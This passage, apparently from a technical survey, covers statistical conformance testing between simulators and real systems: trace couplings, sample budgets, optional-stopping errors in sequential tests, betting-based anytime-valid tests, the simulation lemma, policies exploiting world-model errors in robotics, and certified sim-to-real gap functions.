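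Such a relation yields a step-by-step coupling of whole traces, which remain identical as long as every step succeeds. Bian and Abate prove that with a tolerance of ε per step, the total variation distance after k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, and that no smaller bound holds in general. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000, so even a very small error per step may leave only a weak guarantee for a long trace.

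Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, shows that one widely studied approximate bisimulation corresponds to applying the Lévy–Prokhorov distance to the next-state distributions. In the paper's example, a communication channel that fails with probability ε each time it sends a message is at distance ε from a perfect channel by this measure. Under another measure, based on the Wasserstein distance, the distance is 1, because over an unlimited run the channel almost certainly fails at some point.

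Bisimulation also preserves when chance decides the outcome, which trace distributions leave out. Bian and Abate give two processes that both show a, then a again, then b or c with equal probability. The random choice between b and c happens at the last step in the first process and at the first step in the second. Their traces have identical distributions, but halfway through a run only the first process can still produce either b or c.

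Testers cannot check this property on a physical machine by recording ordinary runs. They would have to save the system's state mid-run and restart from it many times, as Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016) point out in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*. The check can be hard even when both models are fully known. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that deciding some approximate versions is NP-complete.

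Daca and colleagues also prove that no test based on runs can estimate the total variation distance over unlimited time. A fair coin and a slightly biased one are at distance 1, because their long-run shares of heads differ. But any test must stop after finitely many tosses, so it would miss a small enough bias. Conformance tests avoid this problem by fixing the length of the traces.

### What a simulator and a physical run can share

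Two simulators can share all their randomness if they use the same random numbers in the same way, but a simulator and a physical cart can share only some of it. The tester can start both at the same distance and speed and send them the same brake commands. The tester can also record disturbances, such as the slope or dampness of the floor, and replay them in the simulator, so the real run has to come first. The tester cannot share the random errors in the cart's own brakes and sensors, because no one can make those parts follow the simulator's random numbers.

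Even the starting state and inputs that the two runs share are approximate, because Lützow and colleagues note that a real system's true values are often not known exactly. Engineers instead use nominal values taken from state estimates and known commands, with disturbances set to their expected values. If the tester measures the friction coefficient μ as 0.100 when it is really 0.095, the simulated cart stops 42 centimetres short of the real one, even if the simulator is perfect.

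Replaying disturbances can also hide an error. The earlier simulator drew μ below 0.08 in half of its runs, which makes the cart hit the barrier far too often. It would still reproduce every trace exactly if the tester supplied the μ recorded in each real run. Replaying replaces the simulator's own distribution of μ with the real one, so the replayed pairs are not a coupling of the simulator and the real cart. They test the simulator's equations of motion, and the tester must check its distribution of disturbances separately.

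### Matching two separate samples

The model and the system cannot share some of their noise, so a sample of simulated traces and a sample of real ones have no natural pairing. The best coupling depends on the two distributions, which are unknown, so the tester has to estimate it from these samples. With n traces on each side, a standard matching algorithm can find the one-to-one pairing with the fewest pairs more than ε apart.

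Conformal prediction does not apply directly to such pairs, because it needs independent pairs and the algorithm chose these for their closeness. The tester can still get a guarantee by fixing the distance threshold ε in advance. Over repeated tests, a randomly chosen pair from the best matching contains a fair draw from the model and a fair draw from the system, so the whole procedure is a coupling. Replacing one trace changes the number of pairs more than ε apart by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality applies to quantities that no single observation can change by much. Here it implies with 95% confidence that the best coupling's failure probability is at most the observed share of pairs more than ε apart plus about √(3/n), where n is the number of traces on each side. With 1,000 traces on each side, the margin is 5.5 percentage points.

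This margin is the same for traces of any length, but close matches become rare when many independent random influences affect a trace. Suppose each trace consists of k independent readings, all uniform between 0 and 1, and the model is perfect. A model trace and a system trace are within 0.1 of each other at every reading with probability 0.19^k. To expect one such match for a given system trace, the tester needs about 5 model traces when k is 1, 4,000 when k is 5 and 16 million when k is 10. With ten readings per trace and 1,000 traces each from the model and the system, there would probably be no matches, and the perfect model would look entirely wrong.

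A long trace can be as easy to match as a single number. A recording of the cart may contain thousands of readings, but a single random number, μ, determines them all, so matching by rank still works. Traces with fresh noise at every reading are harder to match. Recording and replaying disturbances leaves fewer influences to match, provided the tester also checks the disturbances' distribution. The tester can also reduce each trace to one number, such as its robustness for a particular requirement, which makes matching easy again but limits the guarantee to that requirement.

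## How many runs a verdict needs and when sampling may stop

A simulator is easy to run many times, but every run of a real machine takes time and causes wear, so engineers want to stop sampling as soon as they have enough evidence. Wang and colleagues' conformance test and their algorithm for HyperPSTL formulas therefore both draw traces in batches until the computed confidence reaches a target. Stopping this way saves runs, but both algorithms then give wrong verdicts more often than the target allows.

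### Counting the traces that satisfy a formula

The HyperPSTL algorithm that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 decides whether a formula φ holds with a probability above or below a threshold p:

1. Draw a batch of traces, or of pairs if φ compares two traces.
2. Count how many of the N samples so far satisfy φ. Call this number T.
3. Choose the verdict "above p" if T/N is larger than p and "below p" if it is smaller.
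4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson significance of the verdict. For "above p", this is the probability of getting T or more successes in N samples if the true probability were exactly p.
5. Stop if the significance is at or below the permitted error, such as 5%. Otherwise return to the first step.

If every sample satisfies φ, the significance is p^N, so a threshold of 0.95 and a permitted error of 5% again require 59 samples.

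Wang and colleagues applied the algorithm to their formula about pairs of Toyota engines, which requires both engines to bring their air-to-fuel ratio within 5% of its target at nearly the same time. The simulated engine speed varied around 2,500 revolutions per minute with a standard deviation of 25. The table gives the average number of pairs over 100 repetitions.

| Permitted time difference | Required probability | Verdict | Pairs at 5% error | Pairs at 1% error |
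|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0.95 | True | 59 | 90 |
| 0.15 s | 0.99 | False | 66 | 97 |
| 0.20 s | 0.95 | True | 59 | 90 |
| 0.20 s | 0.99 | True | 300 | 460 |

The 99th percentile of the difference within pairs is therefore between 0.15 and 0.20 seconds. The counts for the "true" verdicts are almost exactly the minimum given by the formula p^N, so hardly any of these tests can have included a failing pair.

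Conformance on a single requirement involves two unknown probabilities, one for the model and one for the system. To check a formula with two probabilities, the algorithm looks for a box around the two observed shares in which every point satisfies the formula. If the shares are 0.95 and 0.93 and c is 0.1, each probability may be up to 0.04 from its observed share before the difference between the two probabilities can reach c. The confidence in the verdict is the product of the confidences for the two sides of the box.

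Nested probabilities, as in the probabilistic matching formula, require a test inside a test. For each system trace, the algorithm draws model traces until it can decide, with a small error α₁, whether enough of them are close. It then counts the system traces that passed and accepts the formula only if it would still hold with Δ fewer passes, where Δ is an allowance for wrong inner decisions. Most of the extra work is simulation, because each system trace is compared with many model traces. An inner test can take very long if the share of close model traces is near its threshold.

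### The error in stopping at the first good result

The Clopper–Pearson calculation is valid only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the cart hits the barrier in fewer than 5% of runs, when the true rate is exactly 5%. If 59 runs produce no hits, the engineer makes the claim at 95% confidence. Otherwise the engineer continues to 93 runs and allows one hit, then if necessary to 124 runs with two hits and 153 with three. Each rule used alone has just under a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim, but using them in sequence raises that chance above 5%.

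| Looks at the data | Latest possible stop | Probability of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 runs | 4.8% |
| 2 | 93 runs | 7.5% |
| 3 | 124 runs | 9.3% |
| 4 | 153 runs | 10.6% |

The error has more than doubled after four looks. If the engineer kept looking indefinitely, the cart would be certain to pass eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray from their true value.

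Both papers by Wang and colleagues contain a proof that overlooks this effect. In the 2021 paper on conformance, they split the probability of a correct verdict by the step at which sampling stops, and assume that a verdict reached at step i is correct with at least the target confidence. But their bound applies to all samples of that size, while the test stops only for those that happen to look convincing. In the example, every test that stops after 59 runs gives a wrong verdict, so the probability of an error given that stop is 100%.

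The worst-case error rate of these algorithms is much higher than 5%. If the true value were exactly at the threshold, sampling would still stop eventually, with the verdict "above" in a fraction *a* of tests and "below" in the rest. These fractions stay about the same when the true value is just under the threshold, where "above" is wrong, or just over it, where "below" is wrong. Since either *a* or 1 − *a* is at least 50%, the error rate is about 50% or more in at least one of these cases.

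Errors this close to the threshold may do little harm in practice. With four looks, a cart that fails in 6% of runs passes about 5% of the time, so the engineer can still rule out a failure rate of 6%, but not 5%. In the 2019 experiments, the algorithm was also right in at least 98 of 100 repetitions of every set-up. The result in the 2021 paper most vulnerable to such errors is the pass for the lane-keeping network with 45 neurons per layer at c = 0.40, because the observed gap was 0.36 and sampling continued for thousands of traces.

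The mistake is widespread in statistical model checking, the field that estimates the probability of a formula by sampling runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies it in the correctness proofs of six earlier papers. It also proves that, for some true probabilities, an endless series of the usual fixed-sample intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, is certain to contain a wrong one. However, the paper found no case in which existing programs based on the very cautious Hoeffding bound failed reliably.

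*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Of ten tools that sample until they reach a requested precision for a probability, only two used a method with a proven guarantee, and both took more samples than necessary.

### Verdicts from eight samples

The 2021 conformance test also has a problem with small samples. Its confidence formula comes from the large-sample distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, but some of its verdicts are based on as few as 8 samples.

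Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, show how the standard t-test can fail when there are few trials. They simulate eight trials of a robot that succeeds 55% of the time, and only the sixth trial is a success. After five failures, the t-test gives an interval that contains only zero. After all eight trials, its upper limit is 0.42, still below the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, gives an upper limit of 0.61 after eight trials, so its interval includes the true rate even though results this poor have a probability of only about 2%.

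The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides the same protection for a whole distribution function. If F is the true curve and F̂ the curve observed in k traces, then

P( the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

To compare two systems, the tester can apply the inequality to each and add the two margins and the two error probabilities. With at least 10 traces from each system, a gap of 1 then supports "does not conform" at c = 0.05 with 95% confidence. Adding the margins understates the confidence when both samples are small. In the earlier example with 100 traces from each system, it guarantees only 46%, compared with about 85% from Underwood and Paillusson's two-sample bound.

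The 8-sample verdicts are probably still right. Even if only four samples came from each model, samples from two identical models would separate completely in 2 of the 70 possible orderings, or about 3%. The models compared in the 8-sample tests also stayed almost completely separated in the longer tests.

### Stopping rules that keep the guarantee

The simplest solution is to choose the number of runs in advance and compute the verdict once. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for this. It needs at most 9,701 runs to estimate any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, while the older Okamoto bound, which many tools use, needs 18,445. A tester can also allot part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and use it to choose the size of the main sample. This takes fewer runs when the probability is near 0 or 1.

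Another repair divides the permitted error among the looks. With four planned looks and an error of 1.25% for each, the total error is at most 5%. For an open-ended test, the i-th look can have an error of 0.05/(i(i + 1)), because these numbers never add up to more than 0.05. This method works with the DKW inequality, so it can repair the 2021 conformance test directly.

If the engineer looks after every 100 real runs and halves the permitted error each time, the evidence required grows as fast as the data. The margin then never falls below 5.9 percentage points, so the test could never establish conformance at c = 0.05. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever looks are evenly spaced and the error shrinks exponentially. They recommend shrinking the error more slowly and spacing the looks increasingly far apart.

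A third kind of test is anytime-valid, so the engineer may look after every run and stop at will. It works like a bet against the hypothesis that the tester hopes to reject. Suppose the simulated cart stops in time in 98% of runs and c is 0.08. The real cart conforms on this requirement if it stops in time with a probability above 0.90, so the hypothesis to reject is that the probability is 0.90 or less. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each run:

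new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − 0.90))

Here y is 1 if the cart stops in time and 0 if it does not. The stake λ may depend on earlier runs but not on the next one. With λ = 0.5, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Stops in time | Stops in time | Hits the barrier | Stops in time |
| Wealth | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

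If the true probability is 0.90, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit. If the probability is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. The engineer can therefore declare conformance as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however many runs that takes. Statisticians call such a wealth process an e-process.

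With this stake, 62 successes in a row are enough, and each failure adds about 13 runs. A higher stake makes the test faster if failures are rare. At the maximum stake, λ = 1/0.90, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.11 and a single failure reduces it to zero. The test then passes after 29 successes in a row, the same number that a fixed-sample test needs if it allows no failures. A badly chosen stake makes the test slower but not less reliable, so Chen and Weng can safely use simulators to choose the stakes.

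The sequential probability ratio test, an older method, uses the same kind of product. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of two specific hypotheses, and for probabilities of 0.945 and 0.90 those ratios are again 1.05 and 0.55. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) extends the test to formulas over several traces. The test allows valid early stopping, but the tester must know in advance that the true probability is at least some margin away from the threshold. Smaller margins require more samples: in slides on the method, Wang, Nalluri and colleagues report about 1,000 samples for a margin of 0.05, 520 for 0.1 and 280 for 0.2 on a protocol with 100 participants.

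A tester who wants an interval instead of a verdict can run a separate bet against each possible value of the probability and keep the values not yet rejected. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence, which means that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true value. In the experiments of Kueffner and colleagues, a program built on confidence sequences needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method, partly because its sampling was also better targeted.

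### A budget for real runs

Suppose an engineer can run the simulator as often as necessary, so that its curve F is known almost exactly. Only the real system's curve is then uncertain, and a single DKW bound is enough. To conclude at 95% confidence that the largest gap is below c, the engineer needs

m ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2(c − δ)²)

real runs, where δ is the observed gap. For c = 0.05 and one planned look, this gives:

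| Observed gap δ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs needed | 738 | 1,153 | 2,050 | 4,612 | 18,445 |

Even the first figure is optimistic, because a perfect simulator would still show a gap by chance. With 738 real runs, that gap is typically about 0.03, which is too large, so even a perfect simulator would almost never pass. Its chance of passing rises to 50% with about 1,900 real runs and 90% with about 2,700.

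Extra looks increase the number of runs needed. With four planned looks that share the error equally, the minimum for an observed gap of zero rises from 738 runs to 1,016. In an open-ended test with looks after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs and an error of 0.05/(i(i + 1)) at look i, the earliest possible pass is at 1,600 runs.

Loosening the tolerance has a much larger effect, since the number of runs is roughly inversely proportional to its square. With c = 0.1, the minimum is 185 runs, and with c = 0.01 it is 18,445. Testing one requirement instead of an infinite family also reduces the number, because the Clopper–Pearson method needs only about 400 runs to estimate a single probability to within 0.05. The guarantee then doesn't cover any other deadline or threshold.

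The simulator does not need an enormous number of runs. In the large-sample formula, comparing m real traces with n simulated ones is equivalent to comparing mn/(m + n) real traces with a known curve. To reach the equivalent of 738 real traces, an engineer needs 820 real traces if there are 7,380 simulated ones, or 1,476 of each if the numbers are equal.

The DKW bound holds for every threshold at once, so a tester can use the same runs to answer further questions. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to bound quantiles and the conditional value-at-risk.

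### Rare failures

A tolerance of 0.05 is of little use for rare events. If the real cart tips over in one run in 50 and the simulated cart never does, the two still conform on "never tips over". Reducing c to 0.001 would raise the DKW minimum to about 1.8 million real runs.

Showing only that the failure is rare takes far fewer runs. After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. An engineer therefore needs 2,995 runs with no failures to establish a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million. If the plan allows for one failure, the 1 in 1,000 limit requires about 4,740 runs. The engineer has to choose between these plans before testing, because extending the test after a failure is the mistake in the 59-run example.

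A failure-free test puts an upper limit on the real system's failure probability, but it cannot show that the simulator's failure probability is right. Simulators with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are both compatible with 2,995 failure-free runs. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% of its value requires observing about 384 failures, which takes about 384,000 runs.

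Averages are also unreliable when rare runs have extreme values. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook 95% confidence interval for an average on samples of 500 runs, using a model in which about one run in 1,000 has a very high value. The interval contained the true average in only 39% of tests. In the other 61%, the high value never appeared in the sample, so nothing in the data suggested that the interval was wrong.

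### Dependent runs and changing systems

All these budgets assume independent runs. If an engineer runs the cart 20 times a day, the dampness of the floor might give any two runs on the same day a correlation of 0.1. For estimating a probability, the day's 20 runs would then provide about as much information as 7 independent runs, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 6.9. The budget of 738 runs would grow to about 2,140, and the test would take 107 days instead of 37. If the floor were identical all day and nothing else varied, each day would count as a single run. Spreading runs over more days therefore provides more information than adding the same number of runs to one day.

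The system may also change during the test. If the brakes wear so that the probability of stopping in time falls steadily from 98% to 82%, the cart will stop in time in about 90% of runs. That figure is correct for the test period but too high for the worn cart that goes into service. Comparing early runs with late ones can reveal a trend, though small differences take many runs to detect.

Betting tests handle dependence between runs better than fixed-sample methods do. The 5% limit holds if the hypothesis is that each run's probability of success, given the results of earlier runs, is 0.90 or less. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the probability was above 0.90 at some point during the test. The probability may have fallen since, so a system that wears out needs monitoring in service, as in the method of Kurečka and colleagues. After a software update, the engineer must start a new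 count or show that the old and new versions conform.

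## Conformance when an agent acts on what it observes

In the tests described so far, the tester sends the same predetermined input to the model and the system. An agent instead chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so the input depends on how the model or the system responds. Even if the tester uses the same policy for both, their inputs can differ. If the simulated cart slows a little more than the real one in the first second, the agent may ease off the brake in the simulator and brake harder in the real cart.

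Feedback can also hide an error. A policy that brakes harder whenever the cart approaches too fast may stop it 2 metres from the barrier on both dry and damp floors. A simulator with the wrong friction would then pass a test of stopping distances, and the error would appear only under a policy that brakes with constant force.

### A door that the tested policy never opens

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor to a charging station. The corridor has a door halfway along. In the simulator, the door leads to a level shortcut to the station, but in the real building it leads to a staircase going down. The simulator is otherwise exact.

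Under the tested policy, the agent always stays in the corridor. The simulated and real traces then have the same distribution, so the simulator conforms on every requirement and at every tolerance. More test runs of this policy would not change the result. Under a second policy, the agent takes the shortcut, reaching the station in every simulated run but falling down the stairs in every real one.

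Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the general point in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can match the traces of one policy but have the wrong dynamics in states that this policy rarely or never visits. Even if the tested policy opened the door in one run out of 200, its success rates in the simulator and the building would differ by only 0.005, so the simulator would still conform at c = 0.05. In a test with 59 real runs, there would be a 74% chance that the policy never opened the door.

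A stronger definition would require the traces to agree under every policy in some set. Dann and colleagues call this requirement infeasible for large or continuous state spaces. Testers cannot try every policy, so a guarantee for all of them has to be derived from a more limited measurement, such as the error in a single step.

### How one-step errors accumulate

The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, turns a bound on single steps into a bound on whole runs. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the total variation distance between the model's and the system's next-state distributions is at most e. Then the distributions of their T-step traces are at most T·e apart in total variation, whatever the policy. A coupling proves it:

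1. Both runs start in the same state, so the agent observes the same thing on both sides and, with the same random numbers, takes the same action.
2. Some coupling of the two next states makes them differ with probability at most e.
3. If they are equal, the agent's next action is again the same, and the argument repeats.
4. By the union bound, the probability of a mismatch in any of the T steps is at most T·e.

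The policy may use memory, because its whole history is the same in the model and the real system until the first mismatch. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version of the lemma for policies with memory, and this version also covers errors in a learned reward.

With e = 0.001, the traces can be up to 0.1 apart after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which holds for any two systems and is therefore uninformative. Bian and Abate's tighter bound is 0.63 after 1,000 steps, which still allows the policy to succeed in most simulated runs and fail in most real ones.

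Researchers often state the lemma for a policy's value, which is its expected total reward when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic bound on the error in value is far too large when γ is close to 1, because it lets the same probability go wrong more than once. They prove a bound that no one can improve. With e = 0.01 and a known reward, the two bounds are:

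| γ | Highest possible value | Classic bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A simple case attains the better bound. A robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a ledge. In the model it never falls, but in reality it falls with probability 0.01 per step and cannot climb back. With γ = 0.99, the policy's value is 100 in the model but about 50 in reality.

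The lemma needs the one-step bound to hold for every state and action, but developers usually measure a model's average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for this situation, in which the error in value has one term for the model's error and another for the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. In the door example, the model's error on the recorded data is zero and the distance between the policies is as large as it can be.

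Total variation is also a strict measure for continuous states, because it can be 1 no matter how small the error is in metres. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures error as a distance, for deterministic systems. Its bound multiplies the accumulated error by L(1 + K) at each step, where L limits how much the dynamics can magnify a difference in state or action, and K limits how strongly the policy's action changes with the state.

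For example, let L be 0.9 and let the model's error be one millimetre per step. If the actions are fixed in advance, K is 0, and the two runs are at most 9 millimetres apart after 20 steps. If K is 0.5, the factor rises from 0.9 to 1.35, and the runs can be up to 1.15 metres apart after 20 steps. This is a worst case, because the formula depends on how strongly the policy reacts but not on whether its reactions correct the deviation, as the cart's feedback braking does.

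### Why training inside a model finds its errors

Developers who train a policy inside a model choose it because it scores well there, and a policy can score well by benefiting from the model's errors. These errors therefore do more harm than they would if they were unrelated to the choice of policy. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a real success rate of 80%, and the model misjudges each of them by an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The policy that looks best will then appear to succeed in nearly 90% of runs. Running more simulations does not correct this overestimate, because it reduces only sampling error, and the overestimate comes from the model.

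*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are almost always possible. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. If a set of policies includes every slight variation of some policy, a model is exploitable on that set unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all have equal value in one of the two. The result still holds when the set contains only nearly optimal policies.

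The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions. The reversal it guarantees may be too small to matter, so the same paper also limits how large a reversal can be. With a one-step error of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the wrong policy can score 9 points out of 100 higher than the right one in the model and 9 points lower in reality. To keep reversals below 1 point, developers would have to reduce γ until the agent effectively plans only about 32 steps ahead, instead of 100.

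Robotics researchers have seen policies exploit such errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, entirely inside a video model learned from 16.5 hours of recordings. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved toward it.

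The team ran these exploiting policies on the real robot, where they failed, and used the recordings to correct the model. Seven such rounds added 4.4 hours of data. A policy trained in the corrected model then lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. This shows that a learned model can be good enough to train in, though ten attempts are compatible with a success rate from 44% to 97%. The procedure corrects only errors that some policy has already exploited, so it doesn't bound the errors that an eighth round might reveal.

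Other groups report similar problems. In several baseline runs for *PlayWorld* (2026), fine-tuned robot policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the video model. The paper recommends using real runs to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the new policy close to the original. *WoVR* (2026) reports that errors build up over a long imagined run until the model shows a success that would not have happened. It therefore starts some imagined runs near the critical moments of a task, so that fewer errors accumulate beforehand. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second network to score how unreliable each eight-frame clip is, and adjusts the reward accordingly. These measures reduce exploitation but do not bound the remaining error, and a policy could also learn to exploit the scoring network.

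A conformance test done before training covers the policy the testers used, but training then produces a different one. Testers can repeat the test with the final policy, which requires new runs of the real system after every round of training, or they can look for a guarantee that covers every policy training might produce.

Dann and colleagues aim for the second option by treating model learning as a game. One player picks the policy whose value in the model is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that difference. They prove that finding the worst policy is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the model's one-step error, according to a separate critic. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing a policy.

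Testers could use the same idea without retraining the model. Abbas and colleagues search for an input on which two systems disagree, and testers could search for a policy under which the model and the real system disagree. As with the search for inputs, finding a large disagreement proves that the model is wrong, but finding none proves little unless the search was thorough.

### Bounding the gap for every state and action

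The main alternative to testing particular policies is to bound the one-step difference between model and system for every state and action, then design a controller that works despite any difference within the bound. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) does this for deterministic systems, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* extends the method to stochastic systems. The uncertainty sets of Lützow and colleagues serve a similar purpose but give a different kind of guarantee.

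| Method | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers | What stood in for reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural gap function | Measured state, no randomness, a known limit on how fast the gap changes | The next state, for every state and input | Two finer simulators |
| Stochastic gap function | Measured state, limited variance, finitely many inputs, a known limit on how fast the gap changes | The average next state, with a stated confidence | The same two simulators |
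| Uncertainty sets | Known smooth equations, independent test cases from the distribution met in use | A new test case from that distribution, with a stated probability | Two simulated systems and recordings of a physical robot |

**Neural gap functions.** Let f(x, u) be the next state that a simple mathematical model predicts from state x and input u, and let g(x, u) be the true next state. A gap function γ(x, u) is at least as large as |g(x, u) − f(x, u)| everywhere. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) Sangeerth and Jagtap construct it in four steps:

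1. Cover the possible states and inputs with small balls, and take the centre of each ball.
2. From every centre, run the model and the system for one step and record the difference.
3. Train a neural network whose output is at least as large as the difference at every centre, and otherwise as small as possible.
4. Add a correction for the points between centres, based on limits on how fast the network's output and the true gap can change.

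A designer can then treat the system as the simple model plus an unknown disturbance of at most γ(x, u), and use existing methods to find a controller that works under every such disturbance. The guarantee doesn't depend on which states the controller visits, so the door problem doesn't arise as long as the grid extends behind the door.

The guarantee requires the tester to be able to measure the whole state and start the system from every point on the grid. Training sets the limit on the network's rate of change, but Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate the limit for the true gap from a finite sample, so a sudden change between two grid points, such as a ridge in the floor, could invalidate the guarantee. With 100 values per variable, two positions and two velocities require 100 million pairs. Each further variable multiplies that number by 100, and a world model that predicts camera images has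 thousands of variables.

In the first experiment, a robot that can move in any direction had to reach a target in a 3-by-3 area without hitting obstacles. The "real" robot was a model in Gazebo, a detailed robot simulator. A controller designed without the gap function drove the robot into an obstacle, but one designed with the function got it to the target. The second experiment, with a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, had a similar outcome. With the published constants for the robot, the correction between grid points is about 0.2, while the learned part is at most 0.11, so most of the bound comes from the grid spacing rather than from any measured difference. For comparison, the robot moves at most 0.3 along each axis in a step.

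**Stochastic gap functions.** The earlier approach designed a controller for a gap without randomness. In 1,000 Gazebo runs with that controller, small random effects caused 44 collisions, which motivated the stochastic version. The new method repeats each one-step experiment 1,000 times and bounds the gap between the model's prediction and the system's average next state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

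A bound on the average trajectory can miss dangerous behavior. Suppose a robot has to pass between two posts, and the model predicts that it will go straight through the middle. If the real robot swerves into the left post in half of its runs and into the right post in the other half, its average path matches the prediction exactly, but it crashes every time. The paper acknowledges that its theorem covers only the average trajectory.

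The published bound also seems too loose to explain the good result. It allows a disturbance of about 0.112 in each position coordinate per 0.01-second step, but the robot can drive only 0.01 in that time. Such a disturbance at every step could push the robot back faster than it can advance, so no controller could guarantee that it reaches the target. The 1,000 collision-free runs therefore do not follow from the bound, but are direct evidence about the controller at one starting point.

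The stated confidence of about 96% has another weakness, which also affects Qin and colleagues' proof for inputs with no known distribution. The argument applies Chebyshev's inequality to each state-input pair separately, then treats the result as valid for all pairs together. For the first coordinate, the failure probability is 0.0028 per pair. The robot has 441 possible inputs in each state, so the union bound exceeds 1 even for a single state. A sharper inequality for noise that rarely takes extreme values might fix this.

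**Uncertainty sets with conformance guarantees.** Lützow and colleagues enlarge a model's uncertainty sets so that the model covers every measured trace. Their guarantee for new traces depends on d, the number of adjustable sizes in those sets. With n measured test cases, the enlarged model covers a new one with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1). A second formula bounds the coverage of the particular model that the tester obtained. For a pendulum with d = 5 and 500 traces, that model covers at least 95% of new test cases, with a confidence above 99.9999%.

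A test case here includes the planned inputs, and all test cases must be drawn independently from the distribution that the model will meet in use. The guarantee therefore covers only typical combinations of state and action, and in this respect it is weaker than a gap function's. Lützow and colleagues say that it does not hold under changed operating conditions. A new policy changes the operating conditions because it changes which inputs occur in which states.

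Models fitted to the weakest conformance relation, which checks each moment separately, reproduced none of the unseen traces from start to finish, even though their reachable sets were nearly as large as those of models fitted to whole traces. Simulation conformance suits feedback best because it checks every step from the measured state, so an agent can choose its actions as it goes. In a small drone example, it required sets about 1.7 times as large as the weakest relation did.

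Of the three studies, only the one on a KUKA industrial robot with six joints used physical data. The drone and the pendulum were simulated, with "real" versions that were 5% heavier and 5% longer than their models. For the robot, the method used 200 measured test cases to produce models that reproduced on average 98% of unseen output traces, just above the guaranteed 97%. Each trace was a half-second window cut at random from one of 34 recorded movements, so the result supports predictions for other moments of those movements but is weaker evidence about movements the robot never made.

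### Bounds for a policy that has changed

Conformal prediction has the same limitation, since it assumes that future traces come from the same distribution as the test traces. If only the policy has changed, testers can sometimes correct for this by reweighting their old data. Suppose they score each real trace by the model's largest one-step prediction error along it. They then give each trace a weight w, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. They use these weights to find the score that covers, say, 95% of traces.

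The weight is easy to calculate if both policies choose their actions at random with known probabilities. A trace's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The weight is therefore the product over all steps of the new policy's probability for the action taken divided by the old policy's.

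This method requires that the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one takes. The corridor policy never opened the door, so reweighting its traces cannot provide information about the staircase. The policies must also be similar, or a few traces will carry nearly all the weight. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new one chooses the first action with probability 0.9. About 20,000 old traces are then as informative as one trace from the new policy, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

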